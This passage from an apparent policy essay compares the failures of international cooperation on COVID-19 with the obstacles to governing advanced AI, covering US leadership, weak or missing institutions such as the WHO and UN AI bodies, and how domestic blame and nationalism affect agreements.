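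The United States does lead when the rules suit it. It organised the Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that cooperate on secure supply chains and economic advantage. It also helped create the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let it keep its nuclear weapons. It might therefore push for rules that keep dangerous AI from other countries and private groups well before it accepts rules for its own most advanced projects.

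Other countries would struggle to replace the United States as leader. Welsh hoped that middle powers could bring the United States and China together over health. In AI, Chatham House finds, such countries worry about losing access to the technology, so they have little desire for strict rules. The European Union has passed an AI law, but many of the countries that might have copied it have chosen other approaches. The lack of a willing leader is therefore likely to hurt cooperation on AI more than it did on COVID-19, when Europe could help to launch COVAX without American support.

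### Weak institutions and missing ones

Roberts and colleagues divide the obstacles to international rules on AI into first-order and second-order problems. First-order problems arise between states, which distrust one another's intentions and have nobody to enforce their agreements. Second-order problems arise when the institutions that are supposed to help are slow, divided or unable to adapt. The rivalry between the United States and China is a first-order problem, and the WHO's weakness is a second-order one.

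Johnson explains that an organisation like the WHO is likely to disappoint because governments draw it into their disputes if they can easily steer it and call it unaccountable if they can't. The WHO had little protection against its members. The Trump administration, which suspected in 2020 that China was manipulating the WHO, could punish the organisation by withdrawing funding, and China did not have to cooperate with an investigation it disliked.

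Much of this weakness was deliberate, so it is a poor independent explanation of the failure. After the WHO acted forcefully against SARS in 2003, its staff drafted new International Health Regulations to make the powers it had used permanent. Johnson writes that Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia prevented the rules from giving the WHO real power over governments that broke them. Here a first-order problem produced a second-order one. Weak enforcement is also common outside health. Welsh points out that few international agreements provide for punishment, and that any member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with 90 days' notice.

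Even so, the WHO has duties and powers that no body has for AI:

| Task | Outbreaks | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn other countries** | States must notify the WHO | A US-China channel without published alert rules |
| **Declare an emergency** | The WHO's director-general | Nobody |
| **Assess the science** | The WHO and its expert committees | A UN scientific panel |
| **Visit the site** | With the government's consent | No body with a general mandate |

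The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House doubts they will achieve much, because the UN cannot overrule its members on technology and lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with it. The panel could still help meet what Roberts and colleagues saw as the most urgent need, a respected group of experts to give other organisations a common basis for their work, as a UN panel does for climate change. In 2024, however, they doubted that the UN could provide such a group.

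The other arrangements for AI are patchy. Chesterman reports a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. China does not belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 countries founded in 2020. At least four international organisations write technical standards for AI, so companies can choose the ones they prefer. All the G20 governments endorsed fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues found that the European Union applied this principle by banning facial recognition, while China allowed systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

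The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have not filled the gap, partly because a summit has no staff to check whether governments did what they promised. UN talks on autonomous weapons began earlier, in 2014, and on 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

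Roberts and colleagues propose improving existing bodies rather than creating a powerful new one. They note that climate diplomacy made little progress while governments sought a single central agreement, and did better after the failed 2009 Copenhagen summit, when cities, companies and smaller groups of states also began to act. This approach can allow progress on separate problems while the great powers disagree. It is less suited to a limit on superintelligence, because one careless developer could undermine the limit however many cities and companies were careful.

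Nuclear inspections show how long a central body can take to become effective. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Its inspections became much stronger after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered uranium enrichment programmes in Iraq. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, an AI body that took three decades to gain adequate powers would come too late.

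The lack of an international AI institution matters more for some dangers than for others. Preventing misuse requires many countries to share warnings and standards, so having no counterpart to the WHO is worse than having a weak one. Limiting the most advanced models depends mainly on the United States and China, which could negotiate a limit directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear treaties. Overall, weak institutions are probably about as large an obstacle for AI as they were for COVID-19.

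### Blame at home and abroad

Leaders who face an angry public look for someone else to blame, and in 2020 foreigners were the easiest target. American officials blamed China for the virus and the WHO for trusting China. More than 100 countries supported an investigation into the WHO's response. According to Lin, when the American withdrawal took effect six years later, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill still accused the WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan in late 2019. Some of the criticism was fair, but such blame does leaders little harm at home and makes it harder to work with the people they blame.

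Nationalism and populism made this worse. A government that sent scarce vaccines abroad had to explain the decision to its own unvaccinated voters. International organisations often rely on shaming governments that break the rules, but Welsh cites research suggesting that populist leaders may treat such criticism as a "badge of honour". Brazil and Russia resisted health experts' advice, while New Zealand and South Korea readily followed it.

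These differences between leaders explain lockdowns better than they explain hoarding. Very different governments restricted exports and bought vaccines early, because almost any government puts its own citizens first when supplies are short.

Political leaders may find it harder to blame foreigners when a domestic company causes the harm. If an American company's model shut down American hospitals, the president could not easily hold a foreign government or the WHO responsible. The president could blame the company, and many voters would agree, since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. That could help international cooperation if the government responded with binding rules for its own companies, because it would then have something to offer a rival in negotiations.

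But a leader who has praised the company as a source of national strength may find that awkward. Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the voluntary "super intelligence" accord with six AI companies. A government that has told companies to press ahead shares responsibility if they cause a disaster, so it has a reason to play down what happened or to blame hackers, a single engineer or China. It would also be reluctant to let foreign investigators find out the true cause.

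Blame is more dangerous when harm crosses borders. According to Welsh, governments have avoided bringing legal claims against one another over outbreaks because the next one could begin in their own country. The influenza virus that caused the 2009 pandemic was first detected in the United States. That reason for leniency is much weaker with AI, because the strongest models come from two countries. Most other governments could demand compensation without fearing a similar claim against themselves. They have little power to enforce one, but poor countries have shown in the dispute over virus samples that a large group with a grievance can hold up an agreement.

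A backlash against the whole AI industry could also push companies to cooperate. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", since one more accident could turn the public against them all. Welsh describes how they set up confidential inspections of one another's plants, and how a world association later did something similar across borders. AI companies have the same reason to worry about their least careful competitor, though they also have trade secrets to protect from it.

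Nationalism will probably be a greater obstacle to cooperation on AI than it was on COVID-19, because people can be proud of a leading AI company and have jobs and savings that depend on it. Blaming foreigners may be less of an obstacle, at least when a company harms its own country. Overall, domestic politics could damage cooperation on AI about as much as it did on COVID-19, though this is the least certain of the four comparisons.

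The "prevention paradox" Johnson describes, in which successful precautions make people doubt that the precautions were necessary, will almost certainly be a worse domestic problem with AI. In 2020 a German virologist complained that people saw hospitals coping and could not understand why shops had to close. He could point to New York and Spain, where hospitals were in trouble. A government that slowed down AI and avoided a disaster might have no such example to show its voters, who might instead see a rival country that had carried on and seemed to be doing well.
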